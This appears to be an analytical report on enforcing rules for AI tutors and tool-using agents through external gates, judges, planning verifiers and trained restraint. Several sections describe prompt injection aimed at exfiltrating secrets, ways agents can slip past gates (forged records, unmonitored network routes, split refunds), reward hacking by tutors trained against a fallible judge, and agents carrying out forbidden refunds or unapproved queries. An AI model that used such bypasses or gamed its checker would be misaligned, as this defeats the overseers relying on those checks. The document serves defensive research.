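p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 24 this gives 11.7%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by n.

| Replies checked, no leaks found | Highest leak rate at 95% confidence |
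|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,400 | 0.12% |

The 95% describes the method: if the tutor's true rate were above 11.7%, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean by luck. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the tutor's true rate is below 11.7%.

Pisan reported 100% compliance with the help ceiling in the final run, over roughly two dozen turns. The percentages from the successive runs (54, 77, 96 and 100) would fit 26 turns, in which case the last improvement came from a single reply. At 95% confidence, 26 turns without a breach are still consistent with a breach rate as high as 10.9%, while Pisan's target was at most 5%. There is less evidence on over-blocking, because only some of the turns were honest requests. The judge at first sent back 43% of these, which would fit three out of seven or six out of 14. Even 14 honest requests with none sent back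 would be consistent with an over-blocking rate of up to 19%, and the target was again 5%. To support either target, Pisan would need 59 turns of the relevant kind without a failure.

These calculations make the tutor look better than the evidence justifies, for two reasons. Turns from one conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so 26 turns contain less information than 26 separate conversations. The final run also used the same scripted students whose earlier conversations had guided the repairs. A perfect score on familiar material deserves little weight because a system can still fail on a new set, as Kadir's rule-based checker did. Pisan acknowledges that the runs can't replace real student traffic.

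Kadir's later paper on the release gate handles the first issue well. By majority vote, the judges found no leaks in 599 replies worded by fixed code, which would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.50%. But many of the prompts for those replies shared a problem, so Kadir counted the 394 distinct problems instead and reported a limit of 0.76%.

The 2,400 simulations of ES-LLMs without a violation give a much tighter upper limit on the violation rate, 0.12% if each run counts as one trial. But if the simulation scored only the controller's decisions, this is a precise estimate of a violation rate that the design had already fixed at zero.

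### How far to trust the judge

A count of zero violations also depends on who or what checks for them. In Kadir's test of the gate on 480 conversations, three Gemini models checked for leaks before and after the gate acted.

| Judge | Flagged before the gate | Flagged after the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 275 | 219 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 0 |

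All three judges found fewer leaks after the gate was added, so the gate probably helped. But the same tutor leaked in 46% of conversations or in none, depending on the judge. A supplier could advertise a perfect result without making anything up by reporting only the last row.

Taking the majority verdict doesn't solve this if most of the judges miss the same leaks. Kadir's three human raters reached a clear majority on 236 replies. They found 48 leaks, and the model judges' majority caught five of them. It also flagged about two of the 188 replies that the people had passed. The models therefore agreed with the people on 81% of replies, but a judge that approved every reply would have agreed on 80%. An assessor needs both the judge's sensitivity (the share of real leaks it catches) and its specificity (the share of harmless replies it passes).

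A clean test is weaker evidence of compliance when the judge misses leaks. If the judge catches only 10.4% of them, an upper limit of 0.76% on flagged replies corresponds to an upper limit of about 7% on actual leaks. This correction is rough, because Kadir measured the 10.4% on different replies and the human raters often disagreed.

People normally disagree until they share a definition. In *Beyond the Hint*, Burleigh, Han and DiCerbo (2025) of Khan Academy, an online education organisation, studied a chatbot that asks students to explain their mathematics while it assesses them. Three experts marked 120 of its replies for hints that gave away a concept the student was supposed to show. In one example, a student has solved 1.5x = 3 by dividing, and the chatbot asks, "How does dividing undo the multiplication?", which reveals the idea of inverse operations. The experts' first verdicts were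 unanimous on only 53 replies and had a kappa of 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the experts discussed their disagreements, kappa rose to 0.88.

Those 120 replies came from conversations with simulated students. GPT-4o, given carefully worded instructions, agreed with the experts fairly well (a kappa of 0.63). When Burleigh and colleagues repeated the test on conversations with real high-school students, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.20, while that of GPT-5-mini, a newer model, was 0.60. The two sets of replies also differed in other ways, so the change to real students may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who had validated GPT-4o on simulated students and then relied on it in schools would have been using a poor judge without knowing it.

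Errors can also make a tutor look worse than it is. In Pisan's first run, the auditing model wrongly rejected genuine citations, which made compliance of about 77% look like 54%. On 26 turns, that would be six good replies marked as breaches. Pisan investigated because the tutor appeared to over-block honest students and give too much away to manipulative ones, which seemed contradictory. If the auditor's mistake had produced a figure of 95%, probably nobody would have looked. Assessors should therefore read a sample of the replies that passed as well as those that failed.

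### Simulated students and self-marked repairs

Developers use simulated students because they are cheap and don't expose children to a bad tutor. Different kinds have different weaknesses. The four BKT probabilities behind Kadir's simulated students determine how likely each one is to answer correctly, but not what a frustrated student would type to get a solution. Pisan's scripted students press for the answer, but only in ways Pisan thought of.

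A language model playing a student can improvise, but it may poorly imitate someone who doesn't understand algebra. Burleigh and colleagues instructed theirs to ask for help, express uncertainty and refuse to answer. Even so, 62 of the 200 conversations ended early because the chatbot assessed the simulated student as having already shown everything it was checking for. Kadir's release-gate paper cites 2026 research by Scarlatos and colleagues, which found that simulated students created with a simple prompt were similarly unreliable.

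Burleigh and colleagues also tested a fix on conversations with both simulated and real students. In a second step, called self-critique, a language model inspects the chatbot's draft and rewrites it if it gives too much away. In simulation, this cut the share of replies with inappropriate hints from 65.9% to 6.1%, a reduction of about 91%. On real students' conversations, the reduction was 24%, 66% or 75%, depending on the model. The fix helped in both settings, but the simulated result would have been a poor forecast for a school using the model with the 24% reduction.

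Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured. In the simulated study, the critic used the same instructions as the judge that scored the results, so any hint that both overlooked counted as a success. In the real-student study, GPT-5-mini was both the judge and the critic with the largest reduction. It may be the best critic of the three, or it may miss the same problems as a judge that it misses as a critic. Human ratings of the rewritten replies would tell these explanations apart.

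### What an assessor should ask for

A claim of full compliance can concern the rules, the state they are applied to, the controller's decision, the text or the effect on students. Evidence for one of these often doesn't support a claim about another, so an assessor should ask for separate evidence for each.

| Layer | What to ask for | Example from the algebra tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact definitions, the code version and a test of every combination of inputs | Does typing x = 1 count as an attempt? |
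| State | The source of each value, who can change it and how well estimates predict later answers | How many students above 0.95 can solve 3x − 5 = 20? |
| Decision | A log of what the controller allowed on each turn, including overrides | Did it ever allow a hint with no logged attempt? |
| Text | The replies students actually received, on new problems, with the judge's error rates and the amount of over-blocking | Did any reply reveal "subtract 5" before release? |
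| Outcome | A later test without the tutor, compared with a suitable control group | Can students solve new equations alone? |

For the text layer, the assessor should choose the test problems after the developer has finished repairs. The number of separate problems and conversations matters more than the number of turns. The assessor should also ask how many earlier versions failed the same test, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a clean run by luck.

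On this list, ES-LLMs has good evidence about its decisions and some expert evidence that its replies are helpful. Kadir fairly describes the simulation as a preliminary check before studies with students, but the abstract's claim of "100% adherence to pedagogical constraints" is easier to misread.

### What the EU and England require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive or monitor students for prohibited behaviour. The entry on learning outcomes includes evaluations used to steer a student's learning, so it could well cover a tutor with a mastery gate, though probably not a chatbot that only answers questions about algebra.

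A supplier might argue that neither part of its system is high-risk, because the controller is ordinary code and the language model only handles the wording. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, would make this argument difficult. The draft treats several AI systems as one if they work together and materially influence a decision about a person, so that suppliers can't escape the rules by splitting the design. Adding a teacher's approval doesn't change the classification. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, and a running estimate of each student's mastery looks a lot like profiling.

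The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act also requires that people can oversee the systems effectively by design, which includes being able to disregard or reverse their output and to stop them. The school must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the algebra tutor, a teacher would need to be able to open a topic that the mastery gate keeps closed.

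None of this specifies exactly what a tutor must log. An inspector could trace the decision from a record that contains only DENY_HINT, but would also need the tutor's reply to find out whether the student got a hint anyway.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements for education systems to 2 December 2027. A high-risk system on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Suppliers often replace the language model in a tutor, and this may or may not count as a significant change.

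England's guidance deals much more directly with giving answers. The Department for Education first published its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025), in January 2025 and added a part on cognitive development a year later. *Generative AI* now says that products for learners should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner for input before explaining, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". Exceptions should be limited to specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge.

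These expectations don't quite match the school's three rules. The attempt rule is stricter about hints, which the department would allow as a starting point. But it accepts any typed line as an attempt, even if a student enters x = 1 just to unlock help. Code can check that an attempt exists, but a person or a model has to judge whether it is genuine. The standard on worked examples also affects Pisan's ladder, because a student with low mastery can get a complete worked example of another problem at rung H5 without trying anything.

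The department expects products to record prompts and responses, which would give an assessor the text as well as the decisions. Products should also report how often learners ask the system to do their thinking for them and how often it does so. Suppliers should test new versions and models before release and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". If a supplier replaces the algebra tutor's language model, the tests of the controller will still pass, but the evidence about the tutor's replies will be out of date.

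## Applying the pattern to agents that use tools

Much of the uncertainty about the algebra tutor comes from its replies, because nobody can list every sentence that gives away "subtract 5". A refund agent also writes to people, but it moves money only through a tool call with a name and typed arguments, such as refund(order 501, $40, card 7). Because the payment system accepts only calls in this form, code can check the action itself instead of searching text for signs of it.

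### A refund at the gate

A shop's rule "no refund before identity is verified" has the same form as the attempt rule, so a gate can enforce it exactly. Kamath and colleagues, who built Agent-C, wrote such rules for τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The agent may open an order only after it has found a customer by email address, and only if that customer owns the order. A refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card.

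In one test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for the refund to go to a PayPal account. The customer had instructions to complain if the agent refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund policy in its prompt but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With a gate, a similar conversation could go like this.

| Call the agent proposes | What the gate looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
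| Open order 501 | Log: no successful identity lookup | Blocked |
| Find customer by email | No condition applies | Runs, returns customer 88 |
| Open order 501 | Database: customer 88 owns it | Runs |
| Refund order 501 to PayPal | Database: customer paid by card | Blocked |
| Refund order 501 to the card | Database: same card | Runs |

The gate doesn't take the customer's complaint or the agent's reasoning as input, so neither can sway its decision. If the agent proposes a forbidden call, Agent-C makes the model propose another call, up to a fixed number of tries. In the PayPal test, the agent then refused the request and passed the case to a person.

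But a thief who knows the customer's email address would also pass the lookup, just as a student can satisfy the mastery rule by guessing correctly. The shop may therefore want stronger proof of identity.

### Shields and trusted backups

Engineers put similar limits on learned controllers before language models could use tools. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described shields for reinforcement learning. A program builds the shield from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. It also rules out actions that break no rule yet but leave no safe way to continue. For example, if a valve takes three seconds to close, it must start closing before the tank is full.

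The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems, lets a complex controller run the machine and keeps a simple, trusted one as a backup. A switch gives control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

A refund desk is easier to protect than a tank because doing nothing usually leaves the accounts unchanged, and a person can take over. But suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and the gate then blocks the replacement booking. The customer now has no flight, even though both decisions followed the rules. A gate that checks one call at a time can't prevent this.

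### Whether blocking calls costs task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that a gate can make an agent more successful. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, so a cancellation that the policy forbids goes through without an error message. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported a problem.

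Four short programs added to the agents read the database before each change and reject forbidden changes with a reason. With these programs, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the programs handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

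Nearly all the useful blocks came from one gate, which checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. In an audit, it blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly. A precise rule can still be wrong, and developers need to audit each gate separately to notice. Even correct blocks don't guarantee that the agent will complete its task. In one task, the agent kept making calls that were blocked and failed all five times.

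Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a system called FORGE on the same benchmark with newer models and several dozen rules for each business. They ran 1,968 trials with FORGE and 1,968 without it. The table gives the share of successful runs in the two studies.

| Study | Agent | Tasks | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
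| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Airline | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Airline | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Airline | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three models | Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |

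Reddy and colleagues call their GPT-5.2 result only suggestive, because they ran each task five times and didn't repeat the experiment. The similar gain in the other study makes it more believable. The agent that did best without a gate gained nothing, and the retail gain was small. Retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, so a gate has less to correct. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop is small enough to be chance, and it was largely due to a coding error that blocked corrected attempts. Current models are stronger than any in the table and may gain less in success, but a gate still guarantees that a forbidden call won't run, however strong the model is.

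Task success is also a poor measure of compliance. Palumbo and colleagues searched the retail runs that didn't use FORGE for rule breaches that the benchmark doesn't score. In 17 runs the agent looked up product data before identifying the customer, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

Kamath and colleagues give an agent credit only if it finishes the task without breaking a rule, so part of any gain from a gate follows from how they define success. With their gate, Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. The gate made a larger difference on 17 retail tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden. Sonnet carried out the forbidden request in 29% of runs without the gate and in none with it. For a smaller model that the researchers ran themselves, the checks and retries made ordinary tasks take 44%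 longer.

### Checking the plan before the first call

A program can check the agent's whole plan before the agent does anything, to avoid leaving a customer's request half-finished. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *SOTERIA*.

1. A language model writes the plan as a flowchart whose branches depend on what the tools return.
2. A program verifier checks every path through the flowchart against the rules and sends back specific errors, and the model gets up to eight tries to correct them.
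3. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide, while a gate still checks each call.
4. If the gate blocks a call, the remaining branches show the agent what else it could do.

In their example, a plan for cancelling a booking looks it up, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown, so the verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tool.

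A plan can also require later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it. A gate can't force the agent to take them. Agent-C accepts rules about later calls, but it checks only that the agent could still comply. If the model stops too early, the session ends with an error and the required step isn't done.

On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no rule violations and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The lack of violations is unsurprising, since the researchers counted violations with the same formulas that the gate enforces.

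The gain in success may look larger than it is because the comparison agents did badly. Without any guard, Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks in the study by He and colleagues, while the older Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% in the tests by Palumbo and colleagues. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because He and colleagues ran models at low reasoning effort where they could and the setups differed in other ways. Still, the 35-point gap in favour of the older model suggests that careful planning was partly making up for a weak starting point.

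Verified plans didn't remove the need for a gate. With the gate off, agents that had verified plans still committed 12 violations on the 50 airline tasks with one model and 22 with another. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, because the system writes a new plan each time the customer replies. But on long tasks with a single request, planning prevented wasted steps and cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

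### Rules about where data came from

Some actions are dangerous only because of what the agent read earlier. Suppose an agent that normally sends emails is summarising a document from another company, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send out secret merger plans. FORGE lets a developer block an external email if it depends on both untrusted input and secret data.

To apply this rule, FORGE records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and links each point to everything that may have influenced it. It treats everything the model writes as depending on the entire conversation the model was shown. If an untrusted document and a secret file are both linked to the email, the gate blocks the email without checking its text, so rewording the secret doesn't get it through. In a small test, GPT-4.1 mini sent out the plans in all five runs when only its prompt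 forbade this, and in none with FORGE.

This method doesn't work for the tutor's disclosure rule. Every reply depends on the equation, which determines the answer, so the gate would block them all.

Even for agents, the method blocks a lot of legitimate work. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent and a simple defence that repeats the user's request, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, and the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it. A strict rule that blocks consequential actions after any contact with untrusted text cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but also cut completed tasks to 33.2%. Palumbo and colleagues found a much better compromise with rules about individual arguments, such as whether the user had named the recipient. Attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time, and the agent completed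 62.5% of tasks, about a quarter fewer than it did without these rules.

### Missing and forged records

A rule that depends on earlier events needs a record of them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo. Each rule required approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something or moving money. The rules raised an alarm on 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, they raised an alarm on 79.2% of harmless runs.

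The main reason was that none of the 6,899 runs contained an approval. AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky kind. In τ-bench conversations, where the customer keeps replying, the customer gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of cases. The 29.3% figure reflects these recordings more than what would happen in a shop that asks its customers to confirm. It is still a reason for developers not to add approval rules to an agent that has no way to ask for approval.

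More specific rules reduced the false alarms. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues tried a rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. The program identified records by their format, so an attacker who planted one line in that format, naming their own account, got past the rule in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then changed the program to accept a recipient only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. This stopped that attack completely, with no loss of detection.

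The agent can also write records that a gate relies on. Some of the shop's rules require the customer's confirmation, and Agent-C relies on the agent to record it by calling a tool. If the agent misreads "I suppose you could" as a yes, the gate will let the action through. Under the standard for trusted state, the confirmation should come from a button the customer presses. FORGE checks the customer's own messages, but its airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, so agreeing to change one booking could allow the agent to cancel another.

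In another FORGE test, agents needed approval before they could query a database of drug labels. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without a gate enforcing this rule, and none with it. Blocked agents received a message with instructions to keep calling the approval tool until they got approval. The researchers included these instructions to see whether agents could recover from a refusal. In a real system, an agent could satisfy such a rule just by repeating the call, as a student could type x = 1 to unlock a hint.

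### When the facts change after the check

The log and the database can go out of date just after the gate reads them. A clerk might refund order 501 by hand right after the gate has confirmed that nobody has refunded it, and the customer would get the money twice when the agent then refunds it too. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data while Agent-C is working, which will sometimes be false in a busy shop.

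Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the problem on a real database with 16 operations, such as deleting files and granting access. When another user's change arrived between the check and the action, a separate check in advance let through unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same as no check at all.

The remedy is to make the check part of the same database command as the change. What the command checks also matters. After a harmless change, a guard that stops if anything in the system has changed blocked every action, and one that stops if the particular record has changed blocked 80% of them. A guard that retests the actual conditions, such as "not yet refunded", blocked none of these actions and let through no unsafe change that its conditions covered.

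The guard that compares versions of a record also needs the number of the version the agent saw. When Zheng and colleagues let the model supply that number, some models wrote a different one, which occasionally matched the new version by accident. Unsafe changes went through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe changes went through when the program stored the number itself.

### Turning written policy into rules

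Somebody has to translate the shop's policy into code, and the gate will enforce any mistakes in the translation. The refund policy in τ-bench allows refunds to "an existing gift card". The formula that Kamath and colleagues published accepts any payment label containing "gift_card", whoever owns the card, although the refund tool may check ownership itself.

It took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark to write between 24 and 41 formulas with a language model's help and check them by hand. While auditing the results, they still found rules that were missing or wrongly encoded. Palumbo and colleagues also used a language model to translate policies, and they state that the translation carries no guarantee. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

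A language model can translate a policy into rules well. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy for Agent-C, a small agent scored exactly the same as with the handwritten rules. That was one policy with one agent, so a shop should still test its own rules on cases where it knows the right decision. It should also decide what happens when the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through to avoid blocking by mistake, but that default would be bad for refunds.

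### Calls the rules don't cover

The advantage of typed arguments disappears when an argument is free text. In one demonstration, FORGE controlled what a personal assistant could tell its owner's manager. When asked whether the owner was free that week, the assistant drafted a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and stress. No list of forbidden words would catch every such detail, so a second language model judged the draft, and the assistant then wrote one that gave only times. This judge has the same weakness as the tutor's verifier. Palumbo and colleagues don't know how often it would miss a disclosure under attack.

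A command line is free text too. In a demonstration, FORGE stops a coding agent from publishing code until security scans have covered every edit. It recognises publication by the words "git push" in the command, so it could miss a script that publishes the code when run, since the script can have any name. Schneider warned long ago about this problem, where the events a rule checks don't cover every way of performing an action.

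Permitted calls can also add up to a forbidden result. If the limit is $100 per refund, an agent can still issue ten refunds of $99. A gate can prevent this by keeping a running total, as FORGE does when it stops a coding agent from making further edits once 1,000 lines of changes have gone unscanned. But whoever writes the rule has to know which calls to count together, because a refund, a discount code and a free replacement may come from three different tools and compensate the same customer three times.

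Kekatos and colleagues tested their general rules on 483 recorded attacks in which every step but the last looks harmless. The rules flagged the last step in 347 of them. The other 136 ended with an action outside the five risky kinds the rules cover, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. Zheng and colleagues' guard likewise missed all five hazards that they had left out of their declared conditions. A gate allows whatever its rules don't cover unless the developer makes refusal the default, which requires listing every legitimate action.

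Finally, an agent may have a route around the gate. FORGE intercepts the usual tool functions and web requests, but a program that opens its own network connection escapes it. The few attacks that still had an effect in the AgentDojo tests worked through the agent's final written answer, which nothing checked. Finding every route is much harder for an agent that can write and run code than for the tutor, whose words could reach the student in only a few ways.

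It helps if the outside service itself blocks unapproved requests. FORGE can add the service's password after approving a request, so the agent never needs to hold the password. If the shop's payment system accepts only requests with that password, an agent that bypasses the gate can still contact the payment system but can't issue a refund. This works only as long as the agent can't read the password or change the gate's code, which Palumbo and colleagues also assume in their guarantee.

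## Rules outside the model compared with trained behaviour

A payment gate only has to block forbidden payments, but a tutor also has to judge when a student needs help. A capable model that reads the whole conversation may make that judgment better than a system following a short list of rules. The school trial by Bastani and colleagues gives this view some support, because the tutor that protected students' learning had its safeguards in a prompt.

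### A trial in which the guard was a prompt

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots based on GPT-4 in high-school mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a university news site, the study involved nearly 1,000 students in Turkey, in three groups. One group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which had safeguards. The control group used traditional resources such as the textbook. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the chatbots covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

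During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no chatbot, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, taken without chatbots, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, while the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied GPT Base's answers without understanding them, even when the answers were flawed, and misjudged how much they had learned.

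GPT Tutor used teachers' input and was instructed to guide students with hints instead of giving answers directly. Nothing outside the model enforced those instructions, so the benefit came from a soft constraint. The benefit was mostly avoiding harm rather than improving on practice without a chatbot. The trial also can't separate the effects of the teachers' input and of withholding answers.

Exam averages can improve even if a tutor occasionally leaks an answer, because each leak usually deprives a student of practice on only one problem. That weakens the case for a hard rule against disclosing answers during ordinary homework, but less so if students find a request that reliably extracts answers, since they can reuse it every evening and share it with the class.

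### Training a model to hold back

Developers can also train restraint into the model itself. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as a tutor, with another small model playing the student. For each mathematics problem, the training program generated eight complete conversations, scored them, and adjusted the tutor to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

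The score, or reward, was

reward = s + (p − 1)λ

Here s is the share of the student's sampled answers that were correct after the conversation. The value of p is 1 if all the judges, which were also language models, accepted the tutoring, and 0 if any of them found that it leaked the answer or was unhelpful. The size of the penalty for a rejection is set by λ.

With a leak penalty of λ = 0.5, a tutor that gives the answer away can still earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would earn for an honest conversation that leaves the student right 40% of the time. With λ = 1.5, giving the answer away earns at most −0.5, less than the 0 for honest tutoring that fails completely. The penalty discourages leaks, but the trained model can still produce one.

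The table gives results on 500 new problems. The middle column is the rise in the simulated student's success rate from before the conversation to after it.

| Tutor | Rise in success (percentage points) | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
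| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Training with the largest penalty improved the small model on both measures. The trained model also leaked answers far less than GPT-4o, a much more capable model guided by a prompt. Success rose more at λ = 0 than at λ = 1.5, but the difference isn't entirely due to better teaching, because a student who has just read the answer can copy it.

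LearnLM, Google's family of models trained for tutoring, hardly ever leaked answers, but the simulated students it taught improved very little. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that its training may have penalised leaks too heavily. The results are weak evidence about Google's current products because the models are old and the students were simulated, but they show that training can cause over-blocking, just as a gate can.

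Later work trains models to choose teaching moves as well as to show restraint. In *TACT*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) labelled the teachers' turns in 260 real text-chat English lessons with 13 strategies, such as hinting, flagging an error or giving the correct form. They trained a small model first to imitate the teachers and then, by reinforcement learning, to choose suitable strategies. In conversation practice, it is sometimes best to let a small mistake pass so that the learner keeps talking, and it would be hard to write a rule for when to do that. In a blind comparison, 50 learners gave this model the highest average rating of the tutors they tried (5.54 out of 7), ahead of two leading commercial models.

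### What a model learns from a checker

Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, including behaviour the designer would have rejected. With λ = 0, the tutor was rewarded only for the student getting the right answer, and it learned to give the answer away, which it did in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3%. The reward measured correct answers as intended, but correct answers were a poor measure of learning.

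Adding a judge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the tutor hints at the answer in a way the judge doesn't detect, the student answers correctly and there is no penalty, so the conversation receives close to the maximum reward of 1. Honest tutoring receives less because it sometimes fails. Training therefore favours leaks that the judge misses.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found early signs of such shortcuts. Models trained with a low penalty asked questions like "2+3=?", which leave the student only a sum to do, even when their prompt told them not to. The researchers warn about this risk. They sensibly measured leaks with a judge from a different model family than the one used in training, but the two judges may share blind spots. In Kadir's study, a majority vote of model judges caught only five of the 48 leaks that people found. Without human ratings of the trained tutor's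 conversations, the 5.4% could be too low.

*TACT* gives weaker evidence of a related problem. The trained model scored 20.3 percentage points higher than the original on a test built from the same set of strategies as its reward. On outside educational tests, it matched or improved on the original. Those tests measure other things, so the difference doesn't prove that the model just learned to produce what its scorer rewards, but the results give little reason to expect a 20-point gain on other tests.

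A checker that only inspects finished replies puts no such pressure on the model, but training the model on the checker's verdicts does. A school's supplier that uses one checker for training should therefore keep a second one, and some human ratings, only for testing.

### Study modes and Anthropic's "hard constraints"

Large AI companies also offer tutoring within their general chatbots. OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT, launched in 2025, relies on system instructions, text that the company puts before the student's messages. Yang and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that use prompts or special configurations to get tutoring behaviour.

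This is the same kind of guard as GPT Tutor's, with the added weakness that students can leave the mode. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's guardrails when given a control to do so. A school that wants the guardrails to stay on needs to take that control away from students, which ordinary code can easily do.

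Anthropic uses the term "hard constraints" differently. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour and reserves firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. Anthropic calls these rules hard constraints because no instruction or argument is supposed to override them. But the model learns them through training, so it must still recognise a dangerous case and refuse. A controller outside the model would enforce an attempt rule even if the model misunderstood the rule.

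The constitution relies on judgement in most situations and reserves absolute rules for cases where a single mistake could do serious damage. This division is still a useful precedent for tutoring systems.

### When teachers would help and when they would push

Whether a model's judgement is good enough for tutoring is partly an empirical question. *TutorMoments*, a benchmark the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced in August 2026, tests whether a tutor did what each moment called for, whereas many earlier benchmarks reward the same behaviour in every situation, such as never giving the answer.

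In *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real online lessons and marked moments when the tutor should have made the task easier or asked for harder thinking. The researchers chose 520 moments, half of each kind. At each one, a language model replaced the tutor for three turns, another model simulated the student, and a scoring model evaluated the result.

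Each tutor model was scored with each of two prompts: a plain instruction to use everything it knew about great tutoring, and a detailed explanation of when to support, when to challenge and what too much help looks like. Each pair of figures in the table gives the plain-prompt score first, then the detailed-prompt score.

| Tutor | Gave suitable support when needed | Asked for harder thinking when needed | Avoided helping too much |
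|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% → 83% | 9% → 79% | 44% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% → 89% | 16% → 65% | 60% → 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% → 71% | 9% → 49% | 38% → 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% → 74% | 2% → 40% | 19% → 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

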